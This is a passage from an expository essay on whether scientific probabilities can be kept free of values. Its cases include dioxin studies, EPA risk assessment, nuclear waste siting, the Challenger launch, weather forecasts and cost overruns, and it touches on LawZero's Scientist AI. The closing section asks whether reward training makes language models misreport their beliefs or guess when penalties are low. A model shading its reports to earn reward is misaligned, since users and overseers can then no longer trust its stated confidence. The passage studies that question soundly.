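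His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the loss from throwing away a good batch is 1, and the loss from injecting a bad one is 999 for children and 19 for monkeys. Then the doctor should reject the batch if the probability of live virus is above 0.1%, and the vet should reject it only if the probability is above 5%. If the probability is 1%, the doctor should reject the batch and the vet should use it, so a scientist who just declares it safe or unsafe will give one of them the wrong advice. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine worth using. If the scientist reports the 1% probability instead, both can decide correctly.

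Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He seems right, because a forecaster can be 30% confident of a flood without deciding whether "my confidence should be 30%" is certain enough to accept.

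She still needs a method for getting from evidence to 30%, and Jeffrey admitted this was a serious difficulty. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to make the strength of evidence a matter of logic, but there were many possible rules, and he described choosing one as a practical decision. In one family of rules, a number λ sets how much weight the starting probability gets relative to new evidence. If the starting probability of contamination is 50% and ten samples of vaccine are clean, the probability that the next is contaminated is 1/12, or about 8%, when λ is 2, and 25% when λ is 10.

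A statistician could make this choice without considering how bad contamination would be, by picking the λ that best predicted earlier batches. If there are no earlier batches, she has less evidence to use, and might prefer the higher figure because children will receive the vaccine.

### Choices made before the probability

Jeffrey's proposal works only if scientists can reach a probability without considering the consequences of errors. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that they often can't. She examined studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals, and found three stages at which researchers had to make choices that required considering those consequences.

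The researchers first have to choose a method, including a standard of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals they will treat as real. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 chemicals, of which 20 are harmful, and each harmful one shifts the result by two standard errors on average. If the laboratory uses a standard that wrongly flags 5% of harmless chemicals, it will flag 4 of the 80 harmless ones and miss about 7 of the harmful ones. With a 1% standard, it will wrongly flag about 1 and miss about 13. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas reports that even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

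Researchers also have to classify what they see. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that became central to regulation. Pathologists have since re-examined its slides of female rats' livers twice, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and once for the paper industry, and each examination produced a different count of tumours. The seven pathologists in the paper industry's review couldn't agree on every slide, so they voted. Dioxin looks more dangerous if borderline growths are counted as cancers than if they are counted as harmless.

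Hiding the dose from pathologists usually helps prevent bias. In this study, though, the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from heavily dosed rats. Most of the borderline cases were on those slides.

Finally, someone has to interpret the results. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, which might mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold. But each group had only 50 rats. If the dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, there would still be a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of no extra cases in the group. Countries that assumed a threshold set their dioxin limits about 100 times higher than countries, such as the United States, that assumed the risk shrinks steadily with the dose.

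Douglas thinks values should affect which risks of error a scientist accepts, but only when there is a real chance of error with foreseeable effects outside science. Research on the coherence of atom beams, for instance, probably doesn't meet this condition. She doesn't think that wanting something to be true is ever evidence for it. In the later *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she argued more strongly that value-free science is unacceptable in fields that inform policy.

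### Replies to Douglas

Someone who agrees with Jeffrey can reply that scientists should express uncertainty at these earlier stages too. A pathologist could record a 60% chance that a growth is malignant instead of choosing a category. A statistician who can't decide whether there is a threshold could give each possibility a 50% chance. If the cancer risk is 0 with a threshold and 1 in 10,000 without one, she would report a risk of 1 in 20,000 without considering the cost of regulation.

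This shows that the earlier choices don't logically require values, but people still have to make those choices in practice. The pathologist has to decide how long to spend on each slide, and the statistician can't include every possible model. People with limited time will reasonably take more care where a mistake would do more harm.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that the people who apply science should weigh these harms. Douglas replied that they can't weigh risks they never hear about, such as those created by how a pathologist judged borderline slides. She also thinks that scientists, whose statements carry authority, have the same responsibility as anyone else to consider the foreseeable results of being wrong.

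Wendy Parker and Gregor Betz have suggested that scientists can avoid the problem by hedging, for example by reporting that a risk is between 5% and 20%, because they can be surer of a range than of a single number. But a regulator whose threshold is 10% can't decide from that range, and someone still has to judge when the range is wide enough.

Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She argues that scientists who advise governments have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. Suppose an agency asks them to rate each risk as low, medium or high, with "low" meaning below 10%. An adviser whose estimate wavers between 8% and 12% has to choose a label, and it makes sense for her to consider which mistake would be worse. A more detailed reporting format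 would reduce this problem, but busy officials may not want one.

The argument from inductive risk is therefore more convincing as an account of how people with limited time and data work than as a proof that beliefs must depend on values.

### The Red Book

US regulators have tried to put a division like Jeffrey's into practice. In 1983 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published an influential guide to it, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which became known as the Red Book. Its committee included Warner North, one of the authors of the hurricane-seeding analysis. They divided an agency's work into two parts:

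- **Risk assessment** estimates how much harm a substance does. It asks whether the substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose and how much of it people encounter, then combines the answers.
- **Risk management** compares the available actions and chooses one, taking account of costs, technology, politics and people's values.

A dispute over formaldehyde shows why an agency might want this division. According to Mayo (1988), EPA staff had prepared a recommendation to act on formaldehyde by the time the Reagan administration took office in 1981. New officials reassessed the data instead of signing the recommendation. They erased some of the highest risk estimates and gave less weight to studies that had found harm in rats.

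The National Academies committee urged agencies to keep assessment and management clearly distinct in concept, but didn't recommend putting them in separate organisations. It found no clear evidence that separating the staff reduced the influence of management on assessments. Assessors also need to know which actions managers are considering, and managers need to ask how uncertain the results are. The committee preferred written assessments, review by outside scientists and uniform guidelines.

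It also conceded much of what Douglas would later argue. Its first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, lists 25 points where assessors may have to make a judgment when deciding whether a substance is harmful, and 13 more when relating harm to dose. The science often doesn't settle these judgments, and the committee wrote that policy considerations "inevitably" affect some of them.

One of these choices is how to estimate the effect of small doses from experiments with large ones. Even the largest animal study at the time, with 24,000 animals, could measure only the dose that caused a 1% increase in tumours, while regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Several mathematical models may fit the same experimental results but give different estimates for low doses. For one cancer-causing nitrosamine, the dose expected to give cancer to one rat in a million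 was 0.03 parts per billion under one model and 90 times as high, at 2.7 parts per billion, under another.

When the science doesn't favour one assumption over another, assessors often use a cautious default, a standard assumption that is more likely to overstate a risk than understate it. For example, they might use data from the most sensitive species, or count benign tumours as well as malignant ones. Such a default builds a value judgment into the risk estimate, because it treats missing a danger as worse than raising a false alarm.

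Using the same defaults for every chemical at least prevents officials from choosing assumptions to suit a decision they have already made. If officials become more eager to restrict formaldehyde, its risk estimate shouldn't change. But if the agency puts more weight on health and adopts more cautious defaults, all its risk estimates will rise, even though it has learned nothing new about any chemical.

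### How caution compounds

Cautious assumptions can add up to much more caution than anyone intended. Suppose an assessor calculates a risk by multiplying three uncertain factors: how much of a chemical people swallow, how much of that the body absorbs and how harmful the absorbed dose is. The factors are independent, and each has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 5, so each has a 5% chance of exceeding 5.

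An assessor who uses 5 for each factor gets 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. On the logarithmic scale, each factor is 1.645 standard deviations above its median. The three together are 3 × 1.645 above, but the standard deviation of their sum is only √3 times as large, because high and low values partly cancel. The result is therefore this many standard deviations above the median:

3 × 1.645 / √3 ≈ 2.85

This puts it near the 99.8th percentile. The chance that the true risk is higher is about 1 in 450, whereas each assumption might suggest 1 in 20.

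| Estimate | Size of the risk | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 50th |
| Average | 4.2 | 80th |
| 95th percentile of the whole calculation | 16 | 95th |
| Three 95th percentiles multiplied | 125 | 99.8th |

A manager who wants to compare expected harm with expected cost needs the average, 4.2. If she receives 125 and mistakes it for the average, she will overstate the expected harm about 30-fold. If she also lowers her threshold to be safe, she counts caution twice, like the flood program that raised its probability when the loss was large.

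The error can also distort priorities. A second chemical with a precisely measured risk of 20 would be almost five times as dangerous on average as the first, but the first would look about six times worse because nobody knows much about it.

Cautious estimates are still useful if users know they are cautious. The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, notes that the EPA explicitly defines its standard unit of cancer risk as an upper bound. The Red Book committee thought worst-case assumptions could be appropriate for choosing which chemicals to test next, since research should fill the most important gaps, but might be inappropriate for analysing regulations. The assessor can serve both purposes by reporting the whole range of probabilities instead of one cautious number.

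### How later committees revised the division

The Red Book treated risk characterization, the final step of an assessment, as a summary of the science. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Academies report by another Council committee, called this view "seriously deficient" in its first chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, because an accurate summary may answer the wrong question.

Dioxin was one of its examples. In 1994 the EPA completed a $6 million reassessment that drew on an estimated $1 billion of research, but it didn't settle how dangerous dioxin was. The committee doubted that agreement on the danger would have settled much, because people deciding whether to allow a waste incinerator also care about other chemicals, illnesses other than cancer, and whether their town already has more than its share of pollution.

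*Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, the next chapter, describes such a town. Chester, Pennsylvania, already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator when a company proposed a plant to clean contaminated soil. State officials planned to estimate only the risk the plant would add. Residents objected that this ignored the pollution they already lived with, and the regional EPA office agreed to study the total risk. Both estimates could be accurate answers to different questions.

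The National Academies committee wanted affected people to help choose the questions from the beginning and to discuss the analysis with scientists as it developed, which its report calls an analytic-deliberative process. Choosing a question according to people's values doesn't bias the answer, but discussions throughout the analysis give those values more opportunities to influence the answer.

In 2009 a third committee kept the distinction between assessment and management but changed the order of work. In *Science and Decisions*, the National Academies recommended that agencies identify the possible actions first, then design an assessment to compare them. The committee insisted that managers' preferences not inappropriately influence the results.

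It also recommended that the EPA state its default assumptions openly, set criteria for departing from them and calculate how much each departure changes the estimate. Where possible, it preferred probability distributions to fixed safety factors. Some of the EPA's defaults were so familiar that its guidelines didn't mention them. For instance, the EPA often treated chemicals that nobody had studied properly as if their risk were zero. Removing all the cautious assumptions therefore wouldn't make an assessment neutral, because treating missing data as evidence of safety is also a choice about which error to risk.

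### Value choices in building a predictor

Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero accept that human questions and interests shape science, and they regard this as a condition of responsibility, not a defect. They don't want human scientists to be as disinterested as their AI, but they aren't yet sure that an AI can handle the same responsibility.

The threshold formula explains how double weighting led the flood classifier to report 0.46 instead of 0.3. Proponents of the argument think this classifier already had a preference. If errors in flood years count w times as much as errors in dry years, the classifier reports more than 0.5 whenever the true probability is above 1/(1 + w). This threshold equals C₁/(C₁ + C₂) when w is C₂/C₁. An engineer can therefore get the same decisions by training on unweighted errors and applying this threshold afterwards.

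Applying the weighting afterwards lets each user choose a different threshold. It also prevents the weighting from being applied twice. With double weight, the intended threshold is a true probability of 1/3. If the classifier's reports already include the weighting, a user who doesn't know this and applies the 1/3 threshold to them will act whenever the true probability is above 0.2.

Even after removing the weights, engineers face a value choice in picking a scoring rule, because rules that all reward honest probabilities can still rank errors differently. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting a 1% risk as 0.1% is nearly three times as bad as reporting a 50% risk as 55%. Under the quadratic rule, it is about one-thirtieth as bad. A network with limited capacity will therefore devote more of that capacity to rare events under the logarithmic rule. Neither rule favours floods over dry springs,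 so neither expresses a preference in LawZero's sense, but an engineer who worries about rare disasters has a reason to choose the logarithmic one.

Scientist AI requires a share of its training questions to be about listed harms, which raises a similar issue, as does preparing the data. LawZero's software has to separate facts from claims, and some records will be as ambiguous as the liver slides. Its designers can treat doubtful records as claims and let the Predictor estimate how likely they are to be true, much as a pathologist could record a 60% chance of cancer. But the designers still have to decide how reliable an instrument must be before its readings count as facts.

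Developers can make most of these choices without favouring any answer, and can publish them so others can test the alternatives. They also have to decide when the predictor is accurate enough to use, which is Rudner's question applied to the whole system. Operating a dam may require a more accurate version than planning a picnic does.

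## Applied cases in which probabilities and preferences mixed

People with something at stake may fail to weigh evidence independently of what they want, even if doing so is possible in principle. In several well-documented cases, probabilities or forecasts were biased towards somebody's interests. This bias is usually easy to show, but it is much harder to show how those interests influenced the estimates.

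### Four kinds of failure

The town should build its flood barrier whenever the probability of a flood is above 0.2. It can fail to keep its beliefs separate from its goals in four ways.

| Failure | Evidence supports | Forecaster believes | Forecaster reports | What the town does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belief shifts | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Wrongly skips the barrier |
| Only the report shifts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Wrongly skips the barrier |
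| Caution hides in the probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Builds a barrier it doesn't need |
| The decision departs from the analysis | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Skips the barrier anyway |

A forecaster who owns land by the river might convince herself that floods are rare, or she might report a flood probability of 0.1 when she believes it is higher, to keep up the price of her land. A more public-spirited forecaster might report a probability of 0.3, which is higher than she believes, because she thinks an unexpected flood is much worse than an unneeded barrier. A council might also ignore a good forecast, either for a good reason that the analysis left out or for a bad reason.

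The town can't tell from the landowner's reports alone whether she is deceiving herself or the town, but the remedies differ. If she believes 0.3 but reports 0.1, paying her for accuracy gives her a reason to report 0.3. Payment does little if she sincerely believes 0.1, because she then expects to earn most by reporting 0.1.

### Five sites for nuclear waste

In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to find a place to bury the country's most radioactive waste. The department had to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them for detailed study, which meant digging shafts to the depth of the future repository. The U.S. Department of Energy (1986) expected these studies to cost more than $500 million per site. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, put the figure as high as $1 billion.

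The department published a draft ranking in December 1984, using three simple methods of adding up scores. In April 1985, the National Research Council's Board on Radioactive Waste Management told the department that its method was "unsatisfactory, inadequate, undocumented, and biased". The department started again with a full multiattribute utility analysis, the kind of scoring and weighting that had worked well in the public exercise on hazardous waste. Miley Merkhofer and Ralph Keeney, both specialists in the method, helped run it.

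Six panels of technical specialists estimated how each site would perform. Four senior managers supplied the value trade-offs, such as how much money to spend to prevent a death. The managers gave these trade-offs without knowing the specialists' formal estimates, and the specialists didn't know the trade-offs. The department also kept its field offices and their main contractors out of the scoring. The roles were well separated, even though nearly all the participants worked for the same department or its contractors.

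One panel listed events that might happen after the repository closed, including fault movement, a volcanic eruption and someone drilling into the waste. Its members practised on questions with known answers, estimated the probabilities separately, discussed their differences and agreed on a set of figures. For each site, they put the chance that nothing unusual would happen in 10,000 years at 96% to 98%.

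The managers then decided how much a leak would matter. For the first 10,000 years, they used:

utility = 100 × (1 − y)

Here y is the amount of radioactive material released, as a fraction of the legal limit. A site that released nothing would score 100, and one that just met the limit would score 0. The analysts combined this period with the next 90,000 years and found that Hanford, in Washington State, was as good as a site with steady releases of 0.0024 of the limit, for a score of 99.76. The figure for Richton Dome, in Mississippi, was 0.00011, for a score of 99.99. A 22-fold difference in releases therefore changed the score by less than a quarter of a point. That seems reasonable because, under the government's assumptions, releases at the full limit would cause about 700 cancer deaths in 10,000 years, so Hanford's would cause fewer than two.

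The managers used trade-offs to convert 14 kinds of impact in the decades before closure into dollars. They counted a worker's death as $1 million, the death of a member of the public as $4 million, and the worst level of disruption to nearby communities as $500 million. In the table, "other impacts" means impacts on health, safety, the environment and local communities before closure.

| Site | Rock | Releases after closure (fraction of limit) | Other impacts ($ million) | Construction, operation and transport ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
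|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff | 0.00024 | 154 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 0.00011 | 203 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 0.00023 | 193 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 0.00011 | 300 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 0.0024 | 142 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

The sites are listed by overall rank, from Yucca Mountain (first) to Hanford (last). Money makes up at least 97% of every total, so it almost entirely determines the ranking.

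The analysts tested this ranking in many ways. Hanford came last whatever weight they gave the period after closure, with either optimistic or pessimistic estimates. Counting every death as 25 times as costly left the order unchanged. But Yucca Mountain, which ranked first, fell out of the top three when they used pessimistic estimates of its performance after closure and gave that period more than about 35% of the weight.

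Hanford did better only when the analysts changed the costs. When they assumed that every site cost the same, the top three were Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, as long as the period after closure received less than about 57% of the weight. When they counted only health and safety, the top three were the salt sites.

### Why Hanford was chosen

In May 1986 Energy Secretary John Herrington recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. The Radioactive Exchange's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) pointed out that these were the same three sites as in the 1984 draft, although the department had since replaced its method.

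Herrington's reasons appear in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986). One was that the department was choosing a set of sites, and a good set contains different kinds of rock. If each of three sites has a 30% chance of proving unsuitable and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is about 3% (0.3³). But if all three are in salt, and 20 points of that 30% come from a flaw that would rule out salt everywhere, the chance that all three fail is about 20%. Since three of the five nominees were in salt, any set with three kinds of rock had to include Hanford, even though it ranked last.

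This is a good argument, because a ranking of single sites doesn't show which three to study together. But the argument doesn't explain why Herrington chose Deaf Smith over Richton Dome, the salt site that ranked higher. He wrote that Deaf Smith was usually in the top three when the analysts grouped the preclosure impacts in different ways, whereas Richton Dome's position varied. Across the 11 groupings in the analysis, Deaf Smith is in the top three in ten and Richton Dome in seven, but Richton Dome ranks above Deaf Smith in seven. The two counts favor different sites, and the groupings overlap, so neither count means much.

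Herrington's other reason was that costs shouldn't decide the matter. The estimates were preliminary, much of the spending was decades away, and the department's siting guidelines ranked cost among the least important considerations. When costs were left out, Hanford had the lowest impacts before closure.

However, calling cost unimportant doesn't say how much money to spend to avoid a given harm. Suppose each dollar of cost counts as only f dollars, and the managers' other trade-offs stay the same. Hanford overtakes Richton Dome, and so reaches the top three on impacts before closure, when:

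142 + 14,350f < 203 + 9,970f

This requires f to be less than about 0.014, so a dollar spent on the repository would have to count for less than one and a half cents. The managers had counted it as a full dollar when they didn't know the estimates for the sites. Herrington reduced its weight after seeing the results, which the blind procedure should have prevented. In his defence, the guidelines on cost dated from 1984, before the analysis began, and the cost of building at Hanford would matter only if the department eventually built there.

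The department never formally analyzed sets of sites, but Keeney did in another article in 1987. He estimated that studying sites one after another could save the equivalent of $1.7 billion to $2 billion compared with studying the chosen three at once. He also found a set of three that was about $400 million better than the department's.

Critics thought the department had decided in advance. The Washington State Nuclear Waste Board (1987) circulated a state report to Congress that collected their objections. According to the report, congressional subcommittees concluded that the department had distorted and disregarded its own analysis to support Hanford. Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision analyst who had advised the National Research Council's board, had serious concerns about the department's value judgments. A consulting firm working for the state called the recommendation a travesty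 of decision-aiding methods. Washington State was fighting to keep the waste out, so its summary is not neutral, but Keeney had worked for the department and also concluded that Hanford was the least desirable site.

The board itself viewed the method more favorably. In April 1986 it praised the analysis, said it had seen no sign of bias and agreed that such a method should inform a decision but not determine it. But it was disappointed that the department had twice ignored its advice to bring in independent experts. It had warned that relying on the department's own specialists might hide how uncertain the estimates for the distant future were. It also suggested seeking value judgments from outside the department. Its approval didn't cover the underlying data, the scoring of the sites or the final ranking, which it hadn't reviewed.

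In *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, Weiner and Quiggle kept the department's ratings of the sites but took new utilities from 15 students at a university in Washington State, with three students judging each kind of impact. In the new ranking for the period before closure, Richton Dome came first, followed by Deaf Smith, Yucca Mountain, Hanford and Davis Canyon, so Hanford still missed the top three. The sample was tiny, but the exercise shows how much of the original order came from the four managers' values. Weiner and Quiggle could do this only because the department had recorded facts and values separately.

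The Hanford case is therefore one in which the decision departed from the analysis's ranking. The choice may still have been reasonable, since diversity of rock was a legitimate aim that the ranking ignored. Nobody has shown that the specialists distorted their probabilities, but the review didn't examine the scoring, so it couldn't have ruled this out. In 1987 Congress dropped every site except Yucca Mountain. Weiner and Quiggle say that no methodical analysis supported this decision and that it apparently rested on political feasibility.

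### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report on the Shuttle's reliability. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers at NASA, the US space agency, gave the lowest.

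A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 274 years and expect to lose only one. But Feynman cited a safety officer's study of earlier unmanned rockets, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought very careful work might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

The estimates for the main engines varied in a similar way. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, and engineers at the company that made the engines put it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers said 1 in 300, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The consultant had the least to lose and gave the highest estimate, though four opinions are too few to establish a pattern.

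The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 on each flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million, so their figure was far too low.

It is harder to say whether NASA's managers believed the figure. Feynman suggested that NASA may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep its funding, in which case only the reported figure had shifted, not the managers' beliefs. Or the managers may have sincerely believed it because they were so out of touch with their engineers. He also quoted a NASA document which said that the Shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.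 If NASA had confused the two, it was treating a goal as a forecast.

Feynman's evidence is consistent with either a shifted belief or a shifted report. A shifted belief seems slightly more likely for the people who approved launches, because otherwise they would have risked seven lives on a number they knew to be false. But they could also have repeated the official figure for years without asking whether it was true.

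### Rain on television

Weather forecasters get quick and frequent feedback, so they have an unusually good chance to become well calibrated. In 2008 Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim published a study comparing the chances of rain stated by The Weather Channel, an American television network, with what happened at 42 places across the United States over 14 months.

Forecasts for the next few days were accurate when they fell between 40% and 90%. But overall the channel overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September, and its low figures were the least reliable. When it gave a 20% chance, rain fell only about 5% of the time. Forecasts for more than six days ahead were also poorly calibrated, and none gave a 50% chance.

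In his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver describes a likely motive for the Weather Channel's habit of overstating the chance of rain. People who leave their umbrellas at home and get wet blame the forecaster, while people who carry an umbrella on a dry day hardly notice. A vice president of the channel told him that a forecast with no bias towards rain would probably get it into trouble. The channel was hiding caution in a probability, much as regulators build caution into their default assumptions about chemicals, except that viewers had no guideline in which they could read about it.

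The overstatement can cost money. Suppose a farmer loses 1 by postponing her spraying and 10 if rain washes the spray away, so she should postpone whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Over 100 days with a stated chance of 20%, she always postpones and loses 100. If she knew the real chance was 5%, she would spray every time and lose about 50. She loses more because the channel's forecast in effect includes the umbrella owner's preferences, which don't fit her decision about her crops.

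There is strong evidence that the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, but slightly weaker evidence about the motive. Bickel and Kim traced the poor calibration of the lowest and highest figures to the channel's procedure for producing forecasts, which might distort numbers even if nobody feared complaints. Anyone with the channel's record can read "20%" as 5% without knowing the cause, as long as the forecasters don't change their habits.

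### What railways and bridges cost

A planner who wants the government to build a railway has a reason to make it look cheap. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl examined 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion in 20 countries. They compared each project's final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation.

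| Type of project | Average overrun |
|---|---|
| Railways | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% |
| Roads | 20% |
| All projects | 28% |

Nearly nine out of ten projects cost more than estimated. The researchers argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as planners learn from them, but the overruns hadn't become smaller in 70 years. They concluded that strategic misrepresentation, by which they meant lying, was the best explanation.

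If they are right, only the reported forecasts had changed. Interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs support this explanation. Planners and consultants told him they had revised forecasts for public transport because their superiors wanted numbers that would win funding. These accounts are direct evidence that some planners knowingly changed their reports, though they don't show how many did.

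The pattern of overruns is less conclusive than it looks, because governments choose which projects to build. Suppose 100 possible railways would each cost 100, and honest estimators are equally likely to say 80 or 120. A government that accepts only estimates below 100 will build about 50 railways, all of which will exceed their estimates by 25%, even though the estimates for all 100 railways are right on average. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, and it wouldn't disappear with experience if the government kept choosing in the same way. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau made this argument in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013).

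It is well established that approved projects cost more than estimated. Deliberate understatement is plausibly part of the reason. But planners may also be sincerely optimistic, or a government may add stations after approving the budget, so the share of the overruns due to lying remains unknown.

### Do wishes change beliefs?

Outside the laboratory, people with a stake in an event usually also differ from people without one in their information, training and bosses. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random. In the classic design, a participant sees how many cards in a small deck are marked, learns whether drawing a marked card will win or lose her money, and predicts whether the next card will be marked. People predict a marked card more often when it would win them money.

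That looks like wishful thinking, but it seems to affect people's predictions more than their beliefs. Paul Windschitl and colleagues ran five experiments with this design and variations on it in 2010, and found that people were often realistic about how likely a marked card was. But a participant who has to say yes or no about a deck with five marked cards out of ten has no evidence to favour either answer, so she may as well guess what she hopes for. Windschitl and colleagues call this biased guessing. *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, a 1995 article by Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu, also reported little effect of desire on stated probabilities.

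An analyst should ask "how likely is a flood?" rather than "will it flood?", because a person's preferences can sway a yes-or-no answer. Decision analysts already ask for probabilities for other reasons, but this one matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, since either answer would then look reasonable.

Wishes bias predictions more when the evidence is open to interpretation. In an experiment by Guy Mayraz, participants studied a chart of past prices and predicted a later one. All received a bonus for accuracy, but some also received more money if the price was high, and others if it was low. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than those who gained from low ones.

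Hedging would have pushed the predictions the other way, which makes this result stronger. The hydrologist with a house by the river overstated the chance of a flood to get a prize when he most needed one. Likewise, a participant who would do badly if the price fell could have predicted a low price, so that the bonus made up for some of her loss. Mayraz's participants instead leaned towards the outcome they wanted, which suggests that their beliefs had shifted.

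Experience doesn't necessarily stop people's preferences from affecting their predictions. Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor asked American football fans to predict games in every week of the 2008 season and paid them for accuracy. The fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams, and just as optimistic after four months as after four weeks.

### Motivational biases and their remedies

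In 2015 Gilberto Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, the critic of the nuclear waste decision, published a catalogue of biases in decision and risk analysis. They separated cognitive biases, which come from faulty reasoning, from motivational ones such as wishful thinking. Analysts can correct some cognitive biases with logic or by breaking a question into simpler parts. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt judged all the motivational biases hard to correct. The examples in this table are about the flood town, and the remedies come from their catalogue.

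| Bias | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting an event | A developer with riverside plots overestimates the chance of a dry spring | Consult experts with different views; offer hypothetical bets against the dry spring |
| Fearing an event | A resident who was flooded last year overestimates the chance of another flood | Consult experts with different views; break the question into parts |
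| Favouring an option | The barrier's designer underestimates its cost | Use several experts and stakeholders; hold people accountable |
| Seeking confirmation | A hydrologist who predicted a dry spring overlooks high readings | Ask for evidence on the other side |
| Judging by feeling | A councillor who finds the barrier ugly also rates it as unsafe | Use neutral descriptions; check answers with a second method |

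These remedies are sensible, but most rest more on analysts' experience than on tests with experts who have something at stake. Asking for evidence on the other side is probably the best supported. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students mixed evidence about whether the death penalty deters murder. Students who were told only to be fair still favoured the studies that agreed with them. The bias largely disappeared among students who had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

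Paying people for accuracy has worked less well. The football fans and Mayraz's participants were both paid for accuracy, yet their predictions still leaned towards what they wanted, as one would expect if their beliefs had shifted. Payments should work better against deliberate misreporting, but someone who could win a contract to build a railway by misreporting would probably still gain more from the contract than from a fee for accuracy.

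Accountability can also make matters worse. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to an informed audience whose views they don't know. When they do know what the audience thinks, they tend to agree with it. Reporting to a manager who has already promised a safe launch can therefore push a NASA engineer toward judging the launch safe.

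Consulting several experts helps correct for their preferences only if they want different things. If three landowners each give a probability of 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.3, their average is still 0.1, and their agreement makes it look more reliable. This is one reason to take seriously the National Research Council board's complaint about the nuclear waste panels. Even if the department's specialists were honest, there was reason to include a few who worked for someone else.

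An analyst can estimate costs from the record of similar projects instead of relying on the interested party's judgment. Flyvbjerg helped the British government adopt this method, which he calls reference class forecasting. If a rail promoter wants to limit the chance of an overrun to 20%, the analyst adds 57% to the estimate, because about four-fifths of comparable past projects stayed within that margin. This raised the basic estimate for a planned tram line in Edinburgh from £255 million to about £400 million.

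The correction works whether past promoters lied, deceived themselves or were the lucky winners of a selection process, since all three produce the same pattern in the record. But it needs dozens of comparable projects, which exist for railways but not for nuclear waste repositories. Promoters can also learn to expect the 57% correction and lower their estimates further. The analyst would then have to keep updating the correction, and each new figure would be out of date once promoters adjusted to it.

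## Whether training for rewards distorts what language models report

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a test or please a human rater. This second stage may change what the model believes, or only what it reports. The same question arises when a rail promoter's estimate proves far too low. He may have lied or fooled himself, and the estimate alone doesn't show which.

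Researchers can't read a model's beliefs directly, so they estimate them from the probability the network gives each possible answer, the probability the model states when asked, how often it repeats an answer, or activity inside the network. These measures can disagree, so a study's findings may depend on which one it used.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away c points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for "I don't know". A model with confidence p in its best answer can expect p − c(1 − p) points from giving it. Answering therefore pays whenever:

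p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence is above | Expected score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

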